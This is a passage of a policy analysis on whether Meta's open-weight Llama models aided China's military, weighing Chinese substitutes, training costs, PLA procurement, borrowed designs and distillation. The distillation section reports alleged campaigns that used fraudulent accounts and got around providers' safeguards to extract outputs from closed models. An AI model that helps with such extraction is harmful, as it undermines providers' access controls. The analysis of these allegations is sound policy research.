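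### Chinese and Meta models by date

The Foundation for American Innovation argued in November 2024 that the Llama story was not very worrying because a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V2.5, already rivalled the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on most available tests. But DeepSeek released that model in September 2024, three months after the ChatBIT paper, so only older Chinese models could have been used for ChatBIT instead of Llama.

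Most developers report a score on MMLU, a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in English on 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The table shows the developers' own figures for the main open-weight models of the period.

| Released | Model | Weights (billions) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA 1 (Meta) | 13 / 65 | 46.9 / 63.4 |
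| March 2023 | ChatGLM-6B (Zhipu and Tsinghua) | 6 | 40.6 |
| June 2023 | Baichuan-7B (Baichuan) | 7 | 42.3 |
| 11 July 2023 | Baichuan-13B (Baichuan) | 13 | 51.6 |
| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta) | 13 / 70 | 54.8 / 68.9 |
| August 2023 | Qwen-7B (Alibaba) | 7 | 56.7 |
| September 2023 | Baichuan 2 13B (Baichuan) | 13 | 59.2 |
| September 2023 | Qwen-14B (Alibaba) | 14 | 66.3 |
| Early November 2023 | Yi-34B (01.AI) | 34 | 76.3 |
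| Late November 2023 | DeepSeek 67B (DeepSeek) | 67 | 71.3 |
| Late November 2023 | Qwen-72B (Alibaba) | 72 | 77.4 |
| 18 April 2024 | Llama 3 (Meta) | 8 / 70 | 66.6 / 79.5 |
| Late April 2024 | Qwen1.5-110B (Alibaba) | 110 | 80.4 |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 (DeepSeek) | 236 | 78.5 |

ChatBIT's base was probably the 13-billion-weight LLaMA 1. No Chinese model of similar size matched it for about four and a half months, from late February 2023 until 11 July, when Baichuan-13B came out and scored almost five points higher. Even during those months, the gap was not enormous. ChatGLM-6B scored six points lower with half as many weights. Zhipu and Tsinghua had also released GLM-130B to researchers in August 2022, and it scored 44.8, only two points below LLaMA-13B. But it had ten times as many weights, so it needed far better hardware than the Armed Police group's two cards.

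If the base was instead the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, the window lasted only a couple of weeks, until Qwen-7B.

Meta's largest models had a longer lead at first. No Chinese open-weight model in the table matched the 65-billion-weight LLaMA 1 until Qwen-14B came out seven months later. The 70-billion-weight Llama 2, which NORINCO's researchers proposed for simulated forces, stayed ahead for three and a half months, until Yi-34B came out. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3 stayed ahead for about a week. So Meta's strongest releases could have given a Chinese laboratory a head start of several months in 2023, but no longer could by the time the ChatBIT paper appeared.

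These comparisons are in English, which favors Llama. On C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese that also has four options per question, Baichuan's developers reported 28.5% for LLaMA-13B, barely better than guessing, and 52.4% for Baichuan-13B. ChatGLM-6B's developers reported 38.9% for their model, which came out less than three weeks after LLaMA 1. For someone who wanted a chatbot to discuss military affairs in Chinese, there was hardly any time when LLaMA was the better choice. But ChatBIT was meant for open-source intelligence, and much of the material that a Chinese analyst of foreign armed forces reads is in English. A team that cared mainly about foreign sources could reasonably have preferred LLaMA-13B in the spring of 2023.

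Small differences in these scores are weak evidence that one model is better than another. The developers tested their models in different ways, and some of the questions may have been in a model's training data, because they circulate online. MMLU also doesn't test how well a model writes intelligence summaries. The dates when one model overtook another could easily be off by a month or two. The comparison also doesn't account for Llama's influence on the Chinese models. Several of their developers borrowed from Llama's published design and might have been slower without it.

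### What a home-made substitute would have cost

During the window the PLA could also have trained a model itself. Meta's paper on LLaMA 1 puts the training of the 13-billion-weight version at 135,168 hours on Nvidia A100 processors. Kapoor and colleagues' estimate for Llama 2 works out at roughly $1.80 per processor hour, and at that price:

*135,168 hours × $1.80 per hour ≈ $243,000*

The $243,000 covers one successful training run. Failed attempts, data and salaries would have added to it, but even ten times that amount, about $2.4 million, would be negligible for the PLA. ChatBIT's developers had a municipal grant that would probably not have covered even the $243,000. A free base model may well have determined whether this project happened, without making much difference to what the Chinese military as a whole could afford.

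Fine-tuning is far cheaper. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token:

*operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens*

Meta trained LLaMA-13B on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion, or 7.8 × 10²², operations. The length of ChatBIT's 100,000 records is not public. If they averaged 500 tokens and the team ran through them three times, the fine-tuning covered 150 million tokens and took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. On those assumptions, the fine-tuning would have cost under $40, and the base model took about 6,700 times as much computation. As a check, Vicuna's makers fine-tuned a model of the same size on longer conversations for around $300, still only about an eight-hundredth of the cost of the base model. On either estimate, Meta had done more than 99% of the computing behind ChatBIT.

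Time and chips were probably bigger obstacles than money. The training run would have taken about 22 days on 256 A100s, but almost a year on 16. The United States had banned exports of the A100 to China in September 2022. Some were in the country anyway, but someone would have had to gather enough of them in one place or rent them. A Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2025) found 35 patent applications over two years that mentioned A100s, all from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology or the "Seven Sons", a group of universities with a history of defence research. Reuters could not tell whether the chips had reached China before the ban. In July 2024, according to CSET, a PLA unit tried to rent supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide A100s or the older V100s.

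Training a base model also takes people who have done it before, and China had some. The survey by Gao and colleagues lists a Chinese model from 2021, PanGu-α, with 200 billion weights. Baichuan, a start-up founded in April 2023, released a 13-billion-weight model that July, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A military institute would probably have been slower than a well-funded start-up that hired experienced engineers. Still, it is hard to see how doing without LLaMA-13B could have delayed a determined PLA project by more than a year. If the project had been willing to wait for Baichuan's model, the delay would have been less than five months.

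### What the PLA asked for later

Other suppliers and institutes were already working with Chinese base models for similar work before the ChatBIT story broke in November 2024, so they can't have been reacting to the bad publicity about Llama. Haver notes that TRS, the contractor that says it has supplied intelligence tools to military customers, reported adopting a DeepSeek model in April 2024, two months before the ChatBIT paper. In September DataExa, the maker of the Tianji military model, applied to patent a way to fine-tune a military model, with Alibaba's Qwen as the base. In October a NORINCO institute applied to patent a model for every stage of intelligence work, from planning to evaluation, which it proposed to build on ChatGLM.

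DeepSeek became the favourite in early 2025. Haver counted more than 150 references to it in purchasing records, the earliest from that February, and far fewer to ChatGLM and Qwen. By October, Reuters had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that referred to DeepSeek and only one that referred to Qwen, the Taipei Times reported. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found "dozens" of documents over six months with explicit requests for tools based on DeepSeek. These counts overlap, so they can't be added together, and they are small compared with the roughly 25,000 notices that the PLA's purchasing platform posts every day.

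Some of the requests cover tasks that ChatBIT was meant to do. In August 2025, for example, a PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system that could translate, extract key information, answer questions and write documents, according to CSET. In May 2026 the military asked for comments on a project that would run DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax on an internal network without internet access. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes that request and several others from a November 2026 report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. Since the military listed four families of Chinese models for one project, it evidently does not think it depends on any one of them, or on Llama.

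Quality is only part of DeepSeek's appeal. Cheung and Lau cite "algorithmic sovereignty", the aim of not relying on foreign technology, and low demands on computing power, which let DeepSeek run on Huawei's chips. Experts at one PLA academy, however, considered its R1 model too big for small unmanned vehicles and complained that the more compact V3 sometimes made unstable or overly aggressive suggestions, such as assigning too many targets. Still, a military that wants domestic software will often accept a somewhat worse model to get it, so an American release helps it even less.

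The procurement evidence has some weaknesses. Cheung and Lau set out to study DeepSeek, and the House committees were investigating Chinese models, so their examples were likely to be Chinese. None of the searches includes a count for Llama to compare with the counts for DeepSeek. Double counting is also a risk. CSET describes a March 2025 notice for a cyber range (a network on which soldiers practise hacking) that had to work with DeepSeek and support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS reports a 10 July notice with the same two phrases, which may be for the same project.

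Some Chinese models are also built on American ones. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested chips to work with "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model, according to CSET. DeepSeek had published a 70-billion-weight model that January, which it made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 on the outputs of its own R1 model. The laboratory probably meant this model. If so, one of the two models it planned to use was a version of Llama, even though the request appears to show the PLA using Chinese models instead. Anyone who counts model names in procurement records will miss cases like this, though the PLA could presumably have managed with the Qwen model alone.

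The PLA still relies on American technology when it uses Chinese models. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* notes that the PLA uses Chinese language models trained on American chips. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that another Reuters review, covering more than 80 papers and patents, found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed, so this finding is a reason to worry about American AI in general more than about published weights.

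### Zhipu and the PLA

Zhipu has the best-documented connection with military users of any of these Chinese developers, counting everything from patents to alleged visits. Aiwu and the NORINCO institute's proposal were based on its small models, and Tianji's intelligence chatbot apparently used one too. IANS reports that a procurement notice in October 2024 called for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, where users could adapt them. Zhipu may not have known about most of this, because anyone could download its small models, as with Llama 2.

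In an annex to their report, the House committees allege that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, electronic warfare and hacking for espionage. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company, but do not say what the visitors discussed. The House Homeland Security Committee also notes that Zhipu is on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

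Visits in 2026 are weak evidence of which models were available in 2023. If the channel is real, though, it could give the PLA help from a model's developer, which it never had with Llama. A domestic developer can help to install a model, fix its faults or train a special version, whereas Meta forbade military use and the ChatBIT team had to work from the downloaded files alone. A military customer might therefore be better off with a Chinese model, even if it scored slightly lower.

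### Why would anyone with a choice take Llama?

Several military institutes chose Llama, which suggests they saw some advantage in it over Chinese models. This weakens the substitution argument somewhat, but how much depends on when they made the choice.

The ChatBIT team's starting date is not public. If the team began before Baichuan-13B came out on 11 July 2023, it had a sound reason to prefer LLaMA-13B, which was then the best model of its size, at least in English. In that case, LLaMA-13B did give the team an advantage, but only until Baichuan-13B's release. The team could then have switched models and kept its 100,000 records, much as the Armed Police group later moved from GLM-6B to GLM3-6B.

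If the team began later, it passed over both Baichuan-13B and Llama 2, which was free to download and scored eight points higher than LLaMA 1 at the same size. A team looking for the strongest model would hardly have done that. This team may have already had the LLaMA 1 files, or wanted a fair comparison with Vicuna, which also came from Llama. Its choice would then be poor evidence that Llama was better than the Chinese models.

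The patent application that the National University of Defense Technology filed in October 2024 raises the same doubt. It repeatedly mentions Llama 2 7B, which scored 45.3 on MMLU. Qwen-7B, a Chinese model of about the same size, scored 11 points higher and had been available for over a year, so the inventors can't have been drawn to Llama 2 7B by its general ability as MMLU measures it.

Besides familiarity and good documentation, Llama might have had a political advantage over Chinese models, though there is no sign that the ChatBIT team considered it. Haver warns that the PLA's intelligence analysis could become less objective if the PLA uses models built to conform with Communist Party ideology. An analyst who wants a frank assessment of a foreign army might therefore do better with a foreign model, a difference that MMLU does not measure. Some Chinese security researchers have the opposite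 worry, that ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work.

The choice may not have been especially careful either. Gao and colleagues complain that model rankings keep multiplying while military users have no agreed way to evaluate a base model, and they list considerations besides performance, including size, cost, openness and security. The Armed Police group wanted a system that could eventually work on a closed network under Chinese control. The ChatBIT team was writing a research paper with colleagues from two civilian universities, so the base model's country of origin mattered much less.

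By December 2024 Geng Guotong, one of ChatBIT's authors, had named ChatGLM, Qwen and a Baichuan model alongside Llama in a patent application on news briefs, so even he evidently thought it worth claiming that a Chinese model could do the job.

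## Did Llama help China's military indirectly, through Chinese AI companies?

If Chinese developers needed Llama to build their own models, comparing Llama with those models understates how much Llama helped the PLA. A PLA laboratory that switched from Llama to Qwen would still be benefiting from Meta's release. This is probably the best argument that Llama armed the PLA.

In the earlier hypothetical test of intelligence analysis, the Llama chatbot scored 60 and the best Chinese one 57, an uplift of 3 points. But if Chinese developers could have reached only 45 without Llama, the PLA's best alternative without the release would have scored 45, and the true uplift is 15 points.

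Chinese developers could have trained Llama's weights further, copied its design and trained new weights, or learned from Meta's papers and used software written for Llama. Only further training strictly requires the released weights. A company can publish a design without releasing the weights, as Google did with its PaLM model in 2022. A copied design is therefore much stronger evidence about the effects of publishing research than about the effects of publishing weights.

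### Training Llama's weights further

The clearest case is Chinese-LLaMA, whose first version came out in March 2023, about a month after LLaMA 1. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (Cui, Yang and Yao, 2023) explains that LLaMA 1's vocabulary of tokens covered fewer than a thousand Chinese characters. The model had to split every other character into three or four tokens, which made it slow and clumsy in Chinese. The team created 20,000 Chinese tokens and merged them with LLaMA's 32,000, for a total of 49,953 after removing duplicates. This cut one 28-character sample sentence from 35 tokens to 16.

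They then continued training Meta's weights on 20 gigabytes of Chinese text, using LoRA, the low-compute method that the ChatBIT team also used. A Chinese character normally takes three bytes, so 20 gigabytes is about 6.7 billion characters, or roughly 4 billion tokens at the rate of the sample sentence. That added about 0.4% to Meta's training of LLaMA-13B, and a later version with 120 gigabytes added a little over 2%. The team used at most 48 mid-range processors. Yet on C-Eval, the Chinese-language test, Cui, Yang and Yao reported results competitive with models several times larger.

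Without Llama's weights, which no published paper could have replaced, the Chinese-LLaMA team would have needed another base model, such as BLOOM, or the budget to train one. But Chinese-LLaMA was an academic project, and the model families that later became common in the PLA's purchasing records have a different history. Zhipu's ChatGLM-6B, for example, continued a line of models that Zhipu and Tsinghua had begun before Llama existed.

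### Yi and the borrowed design

Yi-34B is a better test of the indirect argument because it was among the best open-weight models in the world, outscoring the largest Llama 2 in November 2023. 01.AI, a Beijing start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, developed it. Soon after the release, a user named ehartford complained on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, that Yi had the same architecture as Llama except for the names of two tensors (tables of weights). 01.AI agreed to restore Llama's names. According to TechNode (2023), a 01.AI engineer said the team had renamed the tensors for its training experiments and had not changed them back before release.

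*Yi* (2024), 01.AI's technical paper, says that Yi's code followed LLaMA's implementation but that the company itself trained the weights from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. That is about three times as much text as Meta used for LLaMA-13B. The New York Times reported that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology by training it with new data, which sounds like what the Chinese-LLaMA team did. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its own open models, said this was a misreading.

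Llama's design was largely public knowledge. EleutherAI traced the main differences between Llama 2 and the original 2017 Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, and found that Meta had invented none of them. Google researchers devised a change to the activation function and a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate words to one another. The method for keeping track of word order came from a Chinese company, Zhuiyi Technology, in 2021. But Meta kept secret the details of its training data and training software. 01.AI had to build its own versions of both, which was most of the work.

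Baichuan's case is similar, since its early models also used the standard design with newly trained weights. *Yi* reports that both Baichuan and Qwen used that design.

Similar code can make a model look more dependent on Llama than it is. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, compared models in a widely used code library and found that the attention code of Alibaba's Qwen3 differs from Llama's by two added lines, two changed lines and an optional switch that is off by default. Across the library, 47 architectures reuse core blocks of Llama's code. But Türkoğlu warns that these counts measure code reuse, not influence on design, partly because the library's maintainers now write new models as edits of old ones. Models with identical code can also have entirely different weights if their developers trained them separately.

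01.AI also learned from Meta's research papers. To make Yi handle long documents, it adjusted a setting in the model's method for tracking word order. It took this idea from a 2023 paper by Meta researchers and needed only the paper to apply it.

The benefit from software tools built around Llama is harder to separate from the release of its weights. 01.AI has credited the Llama community with reducing the effort of building from scratch and letting it use the same software as everyone else. Programmers wrote much of that software because they could download Llama and run it. If Meta had kept the weights closed, another open model might have become the standard, but probably later.

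Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and the DigiChina project, that many Chinese labs initially built "on top of Meta's open-weight Llama model and its architecture". The examples they link to are Chinese-LLaMA, which contains Llama's weights, and Yi, which does not. They also say that the reliance was brief. Many Chinese developers moved to a "mixture of experts" design, which saves computing power by using only part of the model for each token. American chip controls had made computing power scarce in China. By September 2025, Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face.

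### The claim that DeepSeek came from Llama

Sarah Wynn-Williams (2025), Facebook's director of global public policy until 2017, made the most prominent version of the indirect argument. On 9 April 2025 she told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Llama had "contributed significantly" to Chinese advances like DeepSeek. She also said one could draw a "straight line" from briefings the company gave Chinese officials starting in 2015 to the Chinese military's use of Llama.

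She had little first-hand evidence for either claim, because she left more than five years before Meta released LLaMA 1. When Senator Josh Hawley asked whether Llama had something to do with DeepSeek, she answered that this had been "widely reported", according to a transcript published by Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*. She described the briefings as covering artificial intelligence in general and subjects such as facial recognition, photo tagging and data centres. The briefings may well deserve investigation, but the ChatBIT team could download its model in 2023 and fine-tune it without help from a 2015 briefing.

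She went further in her written answers, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), stating that DeepSeek's model and Qwen 3 were both "built on" Llama and "would not be possible without" it. The only source she gave for the claim about DeepSeek was an Amazon post on running "DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama models".

Meta told reporters that the whistleblower's testimony was "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". But the statement, as quoted in CBS News' *Meta whistleblower tells senators Facebook worked "hand in glove" with Chinese government*, was about whether Meta operates services in China. On Llama, CBS could quote only Meta's 2024 remark about a single, outdated version. Meta's denial therefore does little to show whether DeepSeek used Llama.

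DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), says that the company built R1 on top of its own model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. The largest Llama at the time had 405 billion weights and used all of them for every token. Given these differences, DeepSeek could hardly have made V3 by continuing to train a Llama model, and nothing in the paper suggests that it did.

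The "distilled Llama models" in the Amazon post came after R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on R1's outputs so that small models would pick up some of R1's reasoning ability. The distilled Llama models contain Llama's weights, but R1 does not. In this case DeepSeek was improving Llama, so Wynn-Williams's footnote reverses who helped whom.

The evidence still supports two weaker claims. DeepSeek's first general model, from late 2023, closely followed Llama's design, though DeepSeek trained the weights itself. And a military user of one of the distilled DeepSeek models built on Llama would benefit from Meta's work. The PLA laboratory that asked in May 2025 for chips to run "DeepSeek-70B" was probably such a user.

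### How much later would Chinese models have come?

Baichuan's case best shows how much time Llama's design could have saved. The company needed only about three months from its founding to gather data, choose a design and train its 13-billion-weight model, and copying Llama shortened only the choice of design. Without Llama, Baichuan could have used the PaLM paper, which described most of the same design features in April 2022. It could also have started from GLM-130B, BLOOM or Falcon, an open model from Abu Dhabi released in May 2023.

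LLaMA 1 may have saved time in another way, by showing that a fairly small model could become very capable when trained on enough text. Chinese labs might otherwise have wasted money on models that were too large. But DeepMind researchers had already published an experiment in 2022 in which a smaller model trained on more text outperformed a larger one that used the same computing power. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the race among Chinese companies to the shock of OpenAI's ChatGPT, which came out three months before LLaMA 1.

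A delay of one to three months for the Chinese models of 2023 seems a reasonable guess, and six months is about as much as this evidence can support. The delay adds directly to the head start that LLaMA-13B gave a military team working mainly in English, which was about four and a half months if Baichuan's release date is taken as fixed:

*head start = 4.5 months + delay to Baichuan-13B without Llama*

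| Assumed delay | Baichuan-13B would have come out in | Head start from LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | July 2023 | 4.5 months |
| 1 month | August 2023 | 5.5 months |
| 3 months | October 2023 | 7.5 months |
| 6 months | January 2024 | 10.5 months |

Counting Llama's indirect help could therefore more than double the estimated head start. But even with a six-month delay, the Chinese alternative would have arrived about five months before the ChatBIT paper appeared in June 2024.

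It is less certain how the delay would have changed over time. If every later Chinese model had slipped by the same three months, DeepSeek would have released R1 in April 2025 instead of January, and the PLA's requests for DeepSeek would presumably have started in the late spring. The delay would more likely have shrunk, because DeepSeek's later models relied on its own designs and on chips and data that Meta did not supply. But it could also have grown, because projects like Chinese-LLaMA let people without large budgets practise on a good model, and some of them may have taken that experience to Chinese companies. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and it is the hardest part of the indirect argument to dismiss.

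### What would settle it

Comparing weights would settle most disputes over whether a model was made by training Llama further. Such a model normally keeps weights close to Llama's, whereas two models trained separately from random starting points have almost uncorrelated weights. Since Chinese developers publish their weights, anyone can run the comparison, at least for models whose weight matrices have the same dimensions as Llama's.

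Borrowed designs and lessons from papers leave no such trace. To measure their value to a lab, one would need its internal records from early 2023, which might show which experiments it dropped when LLaMA 1 appeared, how long it had planned to spend on them, and whether its first prototypes used Llama's weights even though the released model did not. Published papers rarely help. Of the 40 technical reports on open-weight models that Türkoğlu sampled, only one disclosed the mix of training data, the number of tokens and the computing power together. The reports made 73 claims to a new design or training method, but only 19 came with a controlled test of whether it helped. If developers seldom test their own additions, outsiders are unlikely to work out how much a part borrowed from Llama contributed.

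### American products on Chinese models

American companies now also use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen (Washington Examiner, *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*, 2026). Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor, later briefed the two House committees that investigated the matter. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the three companies were using Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory.

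The House Homeland Security Committee attributes such choices to low prices, easy customisation and performance close to that of leading American systems. Airbnb relies on Qwen, but it could have paid for a closed American model or adapted a weaker open one, and might still have had a comparable product.

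## Would keeping American models closed have kept their abilities from China?

Premise 4 of the argument against open release was that the PLA would have gone without Llama's abilities if Meta had kept the weights closed. William Hannas, the Georgetown analyst, doubted this because of scientific collaboration, but the debate has since focused mainly on distillation and theft. Stealing a closed model requires getting its weights, but distilling it requires only its answers, which the developer sells to customers.

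### How distillation works

Distillation takes a strong model, usually called the teacher, and a weaker one, the student, whose weights the copier can change. In outline:

1. Put a large number of questions to the teacher, chosen to cover the skills the student should learn.
2. Save the answers and throw out the bad ones.
3. Train the student to make the saved answers more probable.

Step 3 is ordinary fine-tuning on text that another model wrote. If *x* is a question, *y₁, y₂, …* are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and *p* is the probability the student gives to each token, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

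*loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)*

where the sum runs over every token of every saved answer. Suppose the teacher says that a missile entered service in "2015", and the student gives "2015" a probability of 10%. That token adds 2.30 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 50%, it adds only 0.69.

Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the word comes from a narrower technique, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015. In their version the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities:

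*loss = − Σ Σ q(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) log p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)*

Here *q* is the teacher's probability, and the second sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, of which LLaMA 1 had 32,000. The teacher might give 70% to "2015", 20% to "2014" and almost nothing to "1970". A saved answer shows only "2015", while the full probabilities also show that 2014 was plausible and 1970 was not. A copier could recover some of this information by asking the same question a hundred times, but would have to pay for each answer.

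Companies that sell access to closed models normally return text, with the probabilities of a few likely tokens at most. Anyone who has downloaded a model can calculate the probability of every possible token. Keeping the weights closed therefore makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

Vicuna, the chatbot that ChatBIT beat, is an early example of the looser kind of distillation. It was trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, so LMSYS did not have to query ChatGPT itself. LMSYS needed both a closed American model as the teacher and an American model with available weights as the student.

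Developers have since found more uses for a teacher model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four. A teacher can write new training examples, write out its reasoning step by step for the student to imitate, and remove errors from training data that came from elsewhere. It can also grade the student's own attempts at a problem, and those grades become the reward in reinforcement learning. In that case, the student may never receive the teacher's solution.

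### The accusations

An April 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party included OpenAI's complaints about DeepSeek. An OpenAI executive told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards to "extract reasoning outputs", according to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*. Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'* reports that OpenAI also alleged DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to grade answers and filter training data. OpenAI added that DeepSeek had probably used leading open models to generate training data too, so publishing weights may have helped DeepSeek in the same way.

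DeepSeek has denied part of this. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, the company wrote that it had not intentionally trained on OpenAI's outputs, although some web pages in its data contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), Anthropic told two senators in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is an average of about 640,000 exchanges a day.

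According to CNAS, Lambert estimated that the first 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. The last column of the table applies the same rate to each company, which is crude because some tasks need far longer answers than others.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic alleged | Estimated tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
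| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 32–85 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 122–325 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 270–720 |

CNAS compares the total for the first three companies with the data DeepSeek used for the supervised fine-tuning of R1, which the research group Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS argues that the volume is larger "by orders of magnitude" even when divided among the three companies. An equal division would give each company 8 to 21 times the R1 figure, but the shares were far from equal, and DeepSeek's was probably smaller than its R1 dataset. The ratio is much higher for MiniMax and Alibaba. Even so, the highest estimate for Alibaba is only about 5% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained R1's base model.

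The number of tokens is an imperfect guide to their value. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and a grade may be only a few tokens long. MiniMax concentrated on coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests it valued what it was getting.

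Anthropic attributed the February campaigns to the three companies "with high confidence" and said that other firms had seen some of the same activity. It published totals and a sample prompt but not the account records, and it competes with the companies it accused. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters and had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times by its deadline. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". His remarks defend the technique but do not address whether the accounts were fraudulent.

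Several American companies have also defended distillation. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) describes a letter of 24 July from Nvidia's chief executive that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. They asked policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised data collection. In August Meta released another open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and said that it had used distillation throughout the training.

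By then the US government was also making accusations. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models on a large scale, according to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3, which ranked second or third in the world on two independent indexes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

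Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made the longest list of accusations in a September advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They called distillation "the core" of the companies' strategy, and alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its K3 model.

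The agencies made at least one mistake. They listed a dozen American models that they said DeepSeek had distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but the list includes Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which all came out in the second half of 2025. DeepSeek later updated both of its models, and the agencies may have meant those versions. Even so, the three American models could not have been used to train the original R1, which shocked the markets, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies gave.

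"Much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models," the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee wrote in Finding 3 of their November 2026 report. Anthropic had made a similar claim in February, attributing the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances "in significant part" to abilities extracted from American models. The committees had classified briefings and consulted American developers, but they also drew on the agencies' September advisory, so the two findings are not independent confirmations.

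### How much of China's progress does it explain?

Uren reports that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote in July that distillation could not "explain away" Kimi K3's performance. OpenAI was among the companies complaining of distillation and had a commercial reason to play K3 down, so his remark deserves some weight. Lambert concluded the same month, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, that distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree", though he has built open models and favours them, which gives him a reason to talk K3 up.

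Lambert pointed to Moonshot's engineering. The company says that a new form of attention, a sparser mixture of experts and better training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning computing power into ability. A developer copying a chatbot can get coding examples from its answers, but not its architecture. K3 also has 2.8 trillion weights, and training a model that large requires solving many practical problems, whatever text it is trained on.

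The dates support Lambert's view, at least about Fable 5. Anthropic launched that model on 9 June, disabled it worldwide after the Commerce Department imposed restrictions on 12 June, and restored it on 1 July. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so Fable 5 had been generally available for about 18 days. At the daily rate that Anthropic alleged for Alibaba, Moonshot could have collected about 11.5 million exchanges in that time, more than enough for fine-tuning. But it had almost certainly trained most of K3 by then. The agencies also accuse Moonshot of distilling older American models since mid-2025, and the dates don't rule out a larger contribution from those.

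On the other side, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the Select Committee that the steady gap between the two countries is a sign of copying. The best Chinese models stay a few months behind the best American ones, and *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) argues that independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. But the seven-month average he cited goes back to 2023, and the agencies trace the campaigns only to "at least late 2024". Companies that read the same research papers as their rivals but have fewer chips could also stay a fairly constant distance behind. Mahmood conceded that the effect of distillation is hard to estimate.

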